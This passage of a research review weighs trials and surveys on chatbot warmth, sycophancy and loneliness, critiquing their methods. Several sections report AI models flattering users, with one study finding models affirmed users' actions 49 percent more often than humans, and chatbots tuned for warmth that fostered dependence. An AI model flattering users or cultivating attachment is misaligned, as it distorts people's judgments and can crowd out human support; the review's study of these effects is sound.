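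The second trial used the same random assignments, but its 1,506 participants had only one session and answered another survey about a month later. Both trials drew on the same pool of people, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

Most of the results compare the average for the two positive doses (the warm versions) with the average for the two negative doses (the cold versions). The researchers left the unsteered model out of this comparison because users could more easily talk it out of its style. Few people choose a chatbot as cold as the cold versions, so a developer who made a typical chatbot slightly less friendly should expect smaller differences than those in the next table. The table gives the main estimates in points on scales from 0 to 100.

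| What participants rated | Warm minus cold | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
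| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |

The AI's style affected how people saw the AI more than the topic did, but the topic had the larger effect on how much they relied on it. Fang and colleagues had found slightly less emotional dependence with personal topics. The results are compatible because the questionnaires differ. The reliance score here includes whether people acted on the AI's advice or used its information, which they are more likely to do after discussing their own career than after debating policy.

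### Appeal over twenty sessions

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, so slightly more than half of the change came from people growing to like the cold versions. Helpfulness ratings remained stable and did not differ between the warm and cold versions.

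Ratings of the AI's appeal were highest at a warmth dose of 0.5 and lower at 1. Attachment and interest in future companionship followed the same pattern. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. An AI that claims to have lived through a divorce might put people off in a similar way, though the trial did not test which behaviours caused the drop.

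To find where commercial systems lie on this curve, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The models' scores for relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28. The researchers conclude that current systems are close to the dose with the greatest effect on users. But 0.28 is about midway between two tested doses, 0 and 0.5, and the curve between them is a cubic equation fitted to only five doses. The trial therefore gives stronger evidence for a peak at moderate warmth than for its exact location. If the peaks for appeal and attachment coincide, a developer who tuned a chatbot only for appeal would also create the most attachment.

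Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the AI, although they did notice it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, people with memory averaged 84 out of 100 and people without it 33. Memory made the AI seem slightly more like a friend (3 points) and AI assistants in general seem slightly more conscious (4.5 points). Even without memory, people rated the warm versions 13 points more personalised than the cold ones, so a friendly style may already create much of the impression that real memory would.

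Mitchell and colleagues expect a user's bond with an AI to grow as the AI remembers more of their shared history. The trial is evidence against a large effect of this kind within a month. It's weaker evidence about longer use, because a person who picked sleep from the menu one day and careers the next gave the AI little history to build on.

### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research, citing Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge. "Liking" is the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting" is the drive to seek or continue it. The two normally rise and fall together, but in addiction a person can crave a drug more while enjoying it less. They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was. For wanting, they mainly used a weekly statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations had finished, a measure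 they call separation distress.

Separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Each week it rose by about 1.9 points across all conditions, and by a further 0.6 for each unit of λ. This implies the gap between warm and cold grew by less than 3 points from the first week to the last, an increase that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

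The timing of the increase raises another doubt, because most of it came in the final week. On the first three Fridays, participants answered the question before a weekend without the AI, but on the fourth they knew they were about to lose it altogether. The increase may show that people dislike endings more than breaks, rather than that their desire for the AI had grown all month.

Participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all conditions, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. The researchers regard this as a sign of trouble, since attachment in a healthy human relationship deepens as its benefits grow. But the warm versions scored 10 points higher on this measure on average, and the estimated difference in the rate of decline would narrow that lead by only about 2 points over the month.

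Kirk and colleagues estimated trends in liking and wanting for each participant, because averages could hide a group in which the two diverged more clearly.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.0% |
| Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
| Rising | Falling | 13.8% |

They call the second pattern, in which people wanted the AI more but liked it less, a signal of "dependency formation". They estimate that one more person would show it for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When they compared people who had a warm version and emotional topics with people who had a cold version and political topics, the estimate was one more person in every 11, or about 9 points.

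The classification behind these estimates uses only the direction of each trend, so they don't show that one person in 11 becomes dependent. Someone whose liking drops slightly and whose sadness rises slightly counts as much as someone with large changes. Warm versions also began with higher ratings and had further to fall. In the largest group, liking and wanting rose together.

### Dependence or something milder

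Stricter definitions require more than a change in two ratings. According to Dolan, chatbot use becomes problematic when people lose control of it, let it crowd out other priorities or continue despite conflict and harm. People in this trial had little opportunity to do any of these things in a paid ten-minute session. Neuroscience News reports that the researchers who studied Reddit posts about chatbot addiction also looked for conflict and for relapse, which can only occur after a person has tried to stop.

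The evidence for attachment in the psychological sense is also incomplete. An article from Harvard's D3 lists four markers of attachment, and the trial directly measures only one of them, distress at separation. One of the trial's reliance questions is about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, which is similar to a second marker, seeking comfort. Neither measure shows whether people felt more secure in the rest of their lives.

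The trial included one behavioural test. After the last task, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye to their AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. About 44 percent did it, and they had reported much more separation distress than those who left (66 points against 36), which suggests that the ratings reflected real feelings. But the warm versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Almost 16 percent of those people felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent of those who said goodbye to the other versions.

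After a month, 44 percent of people said goodbye. Kirk and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.02, which implies that roughly 28 percent did so after a single session. People were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye after a month. Kirk and colleagues write that they were twice as likely, but that treats the ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. The 28 percent is probably a fair estimate of how many people say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

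In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the work of the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) calls the overall pattern "addiction-like". Kirk and colleagues are more careful, noting that a larger dose usually intensifies dependence, whereas the warmest version in their trial produced less attachment than the moderate one. They suggest that the pattern may be better described as displacement, in which AI use takes time from healthier activities. Yet their measure of social health, which included contact with friends and family, was no worse with warm versions. The results fit a milder description, in which many people were a little sorry to lose a chatbot they still liked, and a warm one left them more open to using AI for company.

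The increased interest in future AI companionship is the most worrying result, because it could lead to more use after the study. Interest rose with warm versions of the AI and with emotional topics. People who felt more separation distress were also more interested in AI companionship, but this correlation might exist because people who already liked the idea score higher on both.

### Wellbeing and beliefs after a month

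Kirk and colleagues combined 23 questions about depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into two scores, for emotional and social health. The difference between warm and cold versions of the chatbot was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals are well below 0.2, so even a small average effect is unlikely. A warm chatbot lifted people's mood slightly more than a cold one straight after a conversation, but this lift shrank over the month. De Freitas and colleagues had similarly found relief within sessions that did not accumulate over a week.

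People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether emotional conversations had done harm or political ones had done good, the researchers compared both groups with people who had only one session. The political group's emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations better than theirs, and the emotional group's was no different. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations with an AI may be more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

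That explanation depends on a weak comparison. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, and the published confidence interval for the political group, 0.08 to 0.25, is so far off-centre around the estimate that it probably contains an error. The daily group also answered these questions at the end of its last session, while the single-session group answered them a month after its only conversation. The claim that four weeks of AI use brought no benefit also depends on a weak comparison, because this trial, like the ChatGPT trial, had no randomised group without a chatbot. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included a randomised group that gave up AI assistants for two weeks.

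Participants' beliefs changed more than their health. After a month with a warm version, people rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they *seem*. They also scored 5 points higher on a set of questions about whether such systems really are conscious, have feelings or can suffer, though most still thought they are not conscious. The questions were about AI assistants in general, so people were generalising from one chatbot.

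After a single session, the effect on the second set of questions was less than 1 point and not significant. Kirk and colleagues infer that the change requires repeated exposure. But the single-session group answered a month after its session, while the daily group had just finished one. One conversation may shift beliefs for only a few days. The same could be true of interest in companionship, which a single session also left unchanged a month later. To separate the effects of repetition and recency, the researchers would need to survey the daily group again after a month without the AI.

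### Why ratings after one session mislead

Developers usually train chatbots on preferences that people express after a single short exchange. In this trial, such preferences would have given warm versions an 11-point lead in engagingness, almost three times their lead after 20 sessions. People's first ratings partly reflect the novelty of a chatbot that jokes and shows interest in them, and people give those ratings before they discover whatever they later appreciate in a plainer one.

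The overestimate would not have changed the choice of a developer who cared only about engagingness, because the warm versions were still ahead after four weeks. It could matter to a developer who also considered other effects, such as the 6 extra points of separation distress. That developer might accept the added distress for an 11-point lead but not for a 4-point lead.

The early ratings do appear to give the wrong order for topics. Emotional conversations were 2.6 points more engaging than political ones in the first session, but that lead shrank by 0.22 points per session. At that rate, the two would be level by about the thirteenth session and political conversations slightly ahead by the twentieth. Meanwhile, people relied more on the AI in emotional conversations than in political ones, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

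This trial shows that a user's rating on the first day, even if sincere and accurate, can poorly predict their opinion a month later. Later sections consider whether users choose sycophantic systems and how they rate real chats that show signs of harm.

### Assigned chats and free use

The fixed schedule is the trial's main strength but also an important limit. Everyone had the same number of short sessions, so the effects of warmth are not mixed up with those of time spent, a problem that complicates the ChatGPT trial. But a warm chatbot might do most of its harm by keeping some people talking for hours, which the schedule did not allow.

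Most participants also had little prior interest in AI companionship. In a survey before the trial, 33 percent said they had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 percent, about 80 people, did so daily. The average results are therefore weak evidence about isolated or mentally ill users. Participants could press a button to report harm during any conversation, but they used it only to report technical problems. This is reassuring about acute distress in a general sample, but participants could not report gradual changes they did not notice.

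Most of the measures of attachment are self-reports, and participants who were asked about sadness and connection every Friday could guess what the researchers wanted to know. Participants also had weekly conversations about moral dilemmas, donations to charity and whether they would continue with the study. The conversations about continuing might have made them think of the AI as something they could lose.

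All five versions came from one text-based model, much smaller than the leading systems of the time. A more capable chatbot might stay interesting for longer or use its memory more skilfully. It could also be warm in a different way, since the vector combined humour, claimed emotion, self-disclosure and agreement. Researchers could test these traits by training a separate vector for each. A more direct test of wanting would be to keep the AI available after the fourth week, without paying participants to use it, and record who returns. In the calibration study, Kirk and colleagues had already asked what people would pay for a month's access, up to £30. If people enjoyed the chatbot less each week while their willingness to pay for it rose, that would be much stronger evidence that liking and wanting had diverged.

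## Three weeks of advice from a sycophantic AI

Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot warmer, but the same change made it agree with people more, so the effects of friendliness and sycophancy cannot be separated in their trial. Two overlapping teams have since varied agreement separately from tone, first in single conversations about personal conflicts and then in a three-week trial in which people brought a chatbot their everyday dilemmas.

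### One conversation about a real conflict

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against that person in all four disputes, while GPT-4o's output had supported that person. Participants read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done in the imagined dispute.

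In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version that endorsed the user's actions or one that disapproved of them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, explain that they steered people towards ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, which left room for opinions to change and avoided distressing participants.

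Afterwards, everyone rated on scales from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The next table gives the average rating for the sycophantic version minus the average for the disapproving one.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's tone varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
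| Imagined conflict, with the reply's stated author varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The differences were smallest for real conflicts, probably because people know far more about their own disputes than a chatbot can tell them, but they were still large enough to matter. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 percent after a sycophantic one. Nobody checked whether participants went on to apologise in real life.

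A human-like tone made no significant difference to these judgments. Telling people that a person had written the reply made them trust it more, but did not significantly change their judgments either. Participants also rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and those in the live chat were 13 percent more inclined to return to the sycophantic chatbot.

The main weakness is that there was no neutral version for comparison, so the gap of 1.04 points could mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or some of both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Nobody in the live chat heard the other side of the story, so it's also unclear whose confidence was misplaced.

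A later experiment suggests that the criticism caused part of the earlier effect. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a supplementary study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. These outcomes differ from a belief in being right, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the harm looks less certain when sycophancy is compared with a chatbot that takes no side.

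### What people want from friends and get from a chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues' main work is five studies with 3,075 people, all with analysis plans registered in advance. All five used GPT-4o and varied its instructions. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their views. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side. Because GPT-4o tends to flatter by default, a second pass removed any validating language from the neutral version's replies, which may have made it less sympathetic than an ordinary chatbot. The last two studies added a challenging version, which questioned users' reasoning.

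The researchers first asked 228 people to describe a personal problem and rate the kinds of support they would want, either from someone close to them or from an AI. People wanted more emotional support (d = 0.77) and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) from a person, but their desire for information did not detectably differ between the two. Another 391 people then discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), the two kinds of support that the first group had wanted more from a person, but not for information.

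In the next study, 592 people named someone they would normally consult, discussed their problem with one of the two chatbots, and predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The study ended before anyone had the predicted conversation, so it can't show whether people avoided their friends or found them harder to talk to. Feeling that they had talked enough may also be a good thing if the problem was solved.

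### The three-week trial

In the longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no AI. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns over three weeks, and the chatbot kept no memory from one conversation to the next. They chose from 16 topics about actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Automatic agreement is most likely to cause harm on such topics, so the trial probably shows larger effects than the same chatbot would have across a normal mix of requests.

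All the differences in the next table are between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | When measured |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking close people rather than the AI for advice | 0.37 points smaller (d = 0.19) | During the trial |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20) | During the trial |
| Time spent with others | No significant difference (d = −0.03) | During the trial |
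| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference (d = −0.08) | Before and after |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference (d = 0.01) | Before and after |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference (d = 0.06) | Before and after |

The researchers had named four primary outcomes in advance, and only one, the preference for human advice, clearly differed between groups. People who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. But this difference emerged early and persisted, so it looks more like a quick response to an agreeable chatbot than a slow erosion of the preference for human advice.

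People's messages were consistent with their stated preference. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed 95,000 messages from 1,015 people in a longitudinal study of sycophantic AI. They found that people with a sycophantic or biased chatbot more often treated it as an authority on personal questions. These people asked it to interpret someone's motives, judge who was right or make a decision for them, instead of asking what to consider when making up their own minds.

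The average difference in social satisfaction is small, at 0.19 points, as if about one person in five had given an answer one point lower. Ibrahim and colleagues planned to examine satisfaction but classed it as exploratory, which makes the finding more tentative than one about a primary outcome. Kirk and colleagues found no loss of social health with their warm chatbots, but their measure could have missed people who saw their friends as often as before but enjoyed it less.

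Over the weeks, people did feel increasingly understood by both the neutral and the sycophantic chatbot, and the feeling grew more steeply with the sycophantic one. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where half the participants debated policy, the same feeling declined. In this study everyone brought a personal dilemma, which may explain the difference.

In the final study, 500 participants each had three-turn conversations with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, without being told which was which, and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Participants chose after only three turns, so their choices have the same weakness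 as the first-day ratings that faded in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

### What mediation analysis can explain

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people became less satisfied with their social lives because the sycophantic chatbot made them feel almost as understood as other people did. Participants felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the AI when the chatbot was neutral, compared with 0.13 points when it was sycophantic.

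They tested the explanation with mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that runs through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a remainder. Let X be 1 for people assigned the sycophantic chatbot and 0 for those assigned the neutral one. M is the mediator, here the gap in feeling understood, and Y is social satisfaction. Leaving out random error, the method fits two equations:

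M = i + aX

Y = j + c′X + bM

The coefficient a is the effect of the chatbot on the gap, and b is how much satisfaction differs between people with the same chatbot whose gaps differ by one point. The indirect effect is the product ab, the direct effect is c′, and in this simple linear model they add up to the total effect. The total effect was about −0.19 points and the estimated indirect effect was −0.079, so the gap accounts for 41 percent of the total.

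Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot, so the link from chatbot to feeling understood (a) can be read as causal, but the link from feeling understood to social satisfaction (b) cannot, because how understood they felt was not randomly assigned. For example, someone who falls out with their partner in the second week will feel less understood by people and less satisfied with their social life, whatever the chatbot does. The analysis would count this association as support for the proposed explanation. The two measures also overlap, since feeling understood is a large part of what makes company satisfying.

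The direct effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers included the gap (p = 0.13), but they estimate that more than half of the difference remains after accounting for it. In a similar analysis of the preference for AI advice, feeling understood accounted for 59 percent of the effect, helpfulness for 48 percent and good mood for 34 percent. These shares add up to 141 percent because the mediators overlap, so they can't be treated as separate causes. The randomised comparison is good evidence that the sycophantic chatbot led to lower satisfaction than the neutral one. The explanation is still a plausible guess, which researchers could test by changing how understood people feel while holding agreement constant.

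### What the comparison with no AI shows

Unlike the month-long trials described earlier, this trial had a group without a chatbot. But that group doesn't help us interpret the most worrying result, which concerns social satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues describe measuring social satisfaction in surveys during the trial, while the group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys. They report no comparison with that group on social satisfaction.

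The average satisfaction scores, 5.51 with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one, fit three possibilities equally well. If people without a chatbot would have averaged 5.4, both chatbots improved their users' social lives, the neutral one more so. If they would have averaged 5.8, both did harm. If they would have averaged 5.6, the neutral chatbot helped and the sycophantic one did harm. Both chatbots could also have reduced the time users spent with friends by the same amount.

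The researchers report a comparison with the no-AI group only for emotional wellbeing. Wellbeing did not differ between the three versions of the chatbot, but people who used any of them did slightly better than the no-AI group, a difference the researchers call "suggestive". The benefit may not come from the AI, because chatbot users spent 12 sessions putting a personal problem into words, which can help by itself, and the no-AI group had no equivalent task.

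Dropout also complicates this comparison. About 16 percent of people in the chatbot groups missed at least one session, while 10 percent of the no-AI group missed at least one of their two surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout between groups, but their statistic fits a test of three groups, presumably the three with chatbots, which would leave out the no-AI group.

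### The objection that the alternative may be a friend

Tappin accepts that Cheng and colleagues did a good job of measuring the effect of a more sycophantic AI against a less sycophantic one. But he denies that this shows sycophantic AI harms society. He starts from the point that any harm is relative to what it is compared with, and argues in three steps.

1. In these experiments, the alternative to a sycophantic AI was another AI. One version had instructions to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".
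2. The effect on society depends on what people would otherwise have done about their conflict, such as confiding in a spouse or a friend, or brooding alone.
3. A friend may be just as sycophantic as the chatbot, or more so.

So the same chatbot could be harmful compared with a critical AI but harmless, or even helpful, compared with real life. The first two steps of this argument are hard to dispute. The third is a conjecture, as Tappin says, but the argument holds as long as it is possible.

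Cheng and colleagues report that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The humans were mostly Reddit users and advice columnists. On one of the three sets of questions, the human approval rate was zero by design, because the researchers had selected posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The results were similar when the researchers used paid online judges as the baseline, but those judges were also strangers to the users.

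Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, made a fairer comparison. They told participants that they might win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some participants first discussed the decision with an AI, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The AI affirmed the person's intentions in 87 percent of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47 percent. Outright challenges were rare, at 0 percent for the AI and 3 percent for the humans. So the AI was more agreeable than a human stranger, but a stranger is also unlikely to condemn the user as an adviser did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

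The extra agreement did not visibly change what people did either. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Each average is uncertain by about £4 either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also tested only a single donation, which an adviser's flattery has less room to distort than a long quarrel with a sister.

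*I had nobody to turn to* (2026) examines why LGBTQ+ people use or avoid chatbots for personal advice. Some participants valued an agreeable AI because they had no comparable human support. Others worried that it would never question their behaviour. The same agreeable chatbot could benefit isolated people and harm those who would otherwise have called a frank friend.

### How far the objection reaches

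The best reply to Tappin is that a company deciding how agreeable to make its chatbot only needs to compare versions of it. If a sycophantic chatbot and a neutral one both leave people better off than no chatbot, but the neutral one helps more, then making the product sycophantic leaves users worse off than the neutral version would. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues supports this narrower claim better than the earlier experiments do, because it compares sycophantic AI with an AI that takes no side. The trial gives much less support to the claim that sycophantic chatbots are making society lonelier.

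The no-AI group helps address part of the objection as well. Its members had no task, so they presumably dealt with their problems as usual, which is close to the comparator Tappin asks for. For the outcomes measured in that group, the trial can estimate the effect of adding 12 assigned conversations to ordinary life. It can't isolate the effect of replacing a friend with a chatbot, because nobody recorded whom, if anyone, these people consulted, and some may have used chatbots themselves. Also, people in the chatbot groups discussed subjects from a list, many of which they might never have raised with anyone.

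Using a chatbot may also change what its alternative is. In two experiments by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned one. They rated the AI's support more highly only if they had chosen it. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had wanted a person. Similarly, in *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had spent a week asking chatbots for advice were more comfortable consulting a chatbot than a friend, an acquaintance or an expert.

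If preferences shift in this way, a chatbot that replaces only time spent brooding alone in the first month of use may replace some conversations with friends by the sixth. Neither study followed people long enough to find out. The comparison with a sympathetic friend would be easier to test. Ibrahim and colleagues already had people name the person they would normally consult, so researchers could randomly assign some of them to talk to that person and others to talk to a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then ask both sides of the conflict a month later how it had gone.

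## Whether AI replaces human contact: year-long surveys and a two-week withdrawal

In the trials described so far, researchers told participants when and how to talk to an AI, and no trial lasted longer than about a month. These trials reveal little about whether AI has replaced human contact for people who already use it every day, an effect called displacement. Researchers have looked for displacement by surveying the same users for a year and by paying users to give up AI for two weeks.

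Time spent with a companion chatbot may replace time with friends. A work assistant can displace contact less visibly, because someone who gets an answer from ChatGPT misses the conversation they would have had by asking a colleague. But AI could also increase human contact because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, people who finish their work sooner have more time for friends.

### Which comes first

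Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. A single survey can't show whether the lower wellbeing or the companion use came first.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Each time, participants rated how emotionally isolated they had felt over the past four months, and how often they had used chatbots for social purposes such as companionship, regular conversation or advice on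 life decisions. In each survey, 26 to 30 percent reported some social use.

Suppose that Ana and Ben report the same isolation in January, but Ana has been using chatbots for company more than Ben has. If people like Ana tend to be more isolated than people like Ben by May, then earlier use predicts later isolation. For the reverse direction, researchers compare people who used chatbots equally in January but felt differently isolated, and see who uses them more in May. The simplest model with time lags makes both comparisons:

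L₂ = αL₁ + βU₁

U₂ = γU₁ + δL₁

Here L is isolation, U is social chatbot use, and the numbers mark the earlier and later surveys. α and γ measure how much each persists between surveys. β measures how strongly earlier use predicts later isolation among people who started equally isolated, and δ measures how strongly earlier isolation predicts later use among people who started with equal use.

Folk and Dunn found evidence for effects in both directions. Folk told 404 Media that the two effects were small and similar in size, and warned against calling the pattern a "spiral" because other changes in people's lives could be driving both. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection.

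Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation change more easily than a person's stable sense of being connected. This is plausible, but the positive result depends on a single question, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory. Testing more than one outcome without a fixed plan makes a chance finding more likely.

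### What a time lag assumes

Loneliness in May can't have caused chatbot use in January, but a third factor could have caused both. A new night job, for example, might lead someone to chatbots at once and weaken their friendships by May. Folk and Dunn recorded major events such as moving house, a breakup or the birth of a child, and found that these did not predict more chatbot use later, but slower or smaller changes are harder to record.

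Stable differences between people cause a subtler problem. Ana may usually be lonelier than Ben but have answered the January survey during a good week. By May she is back to her usual level. If her usual loneliness is also why she uses chatbots, the change will look like an effect of the chatbots in the simple model. Researchers can reduce this error by comparing each person with their own average, but that requires at least three surveys and a lot of data. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports an attempt with three surveys in which this version of the model failed to converge, meaning the software found no stable solution. In a simpler model, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness at the next survey in one interval, but it also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

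Because of the gap between surveys, Folk and Dunn's model can detect effects that last about four months but would largely miss the relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured within a single session. The two findings can therefore both be true.

### A year on Character.AI

Most people in Folk and Dunn's sample did not use chatbots socially at all. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, instead followed users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented personas. They surveyed 1,182 users in the United States, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured wellbeing with six statements on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. To measure how intensively people used chatbots, they combined the time people spent on them and their agreement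 with statements such as that they would be sorry if the characters disappeared.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them a year later. They also used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them. Among the 331 people who were still using them, the number who described their relationship with the characters partly as companionship rose from 173 to 217.

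Zhang and colleagues conclude that this sustained engagement predicts lower wellbeing. Leaving out background variables such as age and gender, their equation for intensity of use is roughly

W₂ = 0.75W₁ − 0.03U₁ − 0.08U₂,

where W is wellbeing, U is intensity, and everything is in standard deviations. Wellbeing a year later depended mostly on wellbeing at the start. The coefficient for earlier use, −0.03, was not distinguishable from zero. Only the coefficient for use at follow-up was statistically significant, and the researchers measured that use in the same survey as the wellbeing it is supposed to explain.

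They connect the two surveys by multiplying two associations. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at the start used them 0.42 standard deviations more intensively at the end, and 0.42 × −0.08 gives an indirect association of about −0.03. But the −0.08 association has no time lag. People whose lives got worse during the year may have turned to chatbots more, and the model has no direct path from earlier wellbeing to later use. Folk and Dunn tested that direction and found evidence for it.

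The researchers simulated use at points between the two surveys to check whether the timing of measurement mattered. The association with wellbeing stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start, where the order of events was clearest.

The evidence for displacement has the same gap. Participants reported how much time they spent with others in person only at follow-up, so we can't tell whether that time had fallen. Heavier users spent less of it (−0.17), and people who spent less of it had lower wellbeing (0.14 for each standard deviation of contact). Multiplying the two gives an effect through contact of about −0.02. Zhang and colleagues write that lower contact "mainly" explained the link between chatbots and wellbeing, but −0.06 of the total −0.08 remained after they accounted for it, so contact explains less than a third of the link. As in the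 mediation analysis of the sycophancy trial, the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant, but it had not disappeared.

### When most of a sample disappears

Zhang and colleagues lost 63 percent of their participants, mostly because nearly 60 percent of the original sample had stopped being active on Prolific, the site where they had recruited them. This implies that about nine in ten of those who were still reachable came back, which reduces the worry that people dropped out because they disliked the questions. But leaving Prolific isn't random. The odds of returning were about 37 percent lower for each standard deviation of heavier chatbot use at the start, and about 27 percent lower for each standard deviation of higher wellbeing.

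Losses of this kind can create an association between heavy use and doing badly even if chatbots have no effect. Suppose they have none, and that half of 100 heavy users and half of 100 light users do well over the year, while the rest do badly. Only 20 percent of the heavy users who did well return for the second survey, perhaps because the others became busy with new friends, while 40 percent of everyone else returns. The second survey then includes 10 heavy users who did well and 20 who did badly, compared with 20 and 20 among the light users. Two thirds of the heavy users therefore appear to have done badly, compared with half of the light users.

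Zhang and colleagues adjusted for use and wellbeing at the start, which removes much of the bias from differences that already existed. It can't remove bias from events during the year, as in the example, so they also used Heckman correction. They estimated each person's chance of returning, then added a term based on that chance to the equations for wellbeing and contact. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not their wellbeing or contact. They used the number of tasks a participant had completed on Prolific, which predicted returning better than anything else. It's a reasonable choice, though people who do hundreds of paid surveys may also spend more time at home alone.

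The correction for dropout made little difference to the wellbeing results, but its term was significant in the equation for in-person contact. Returning participants who resembled typical dropouts spent more time with others. The users who dropped out may therefore have been more sociable than those who stayed, and it's unknown whether chatbots displaced any of their in-person contact.

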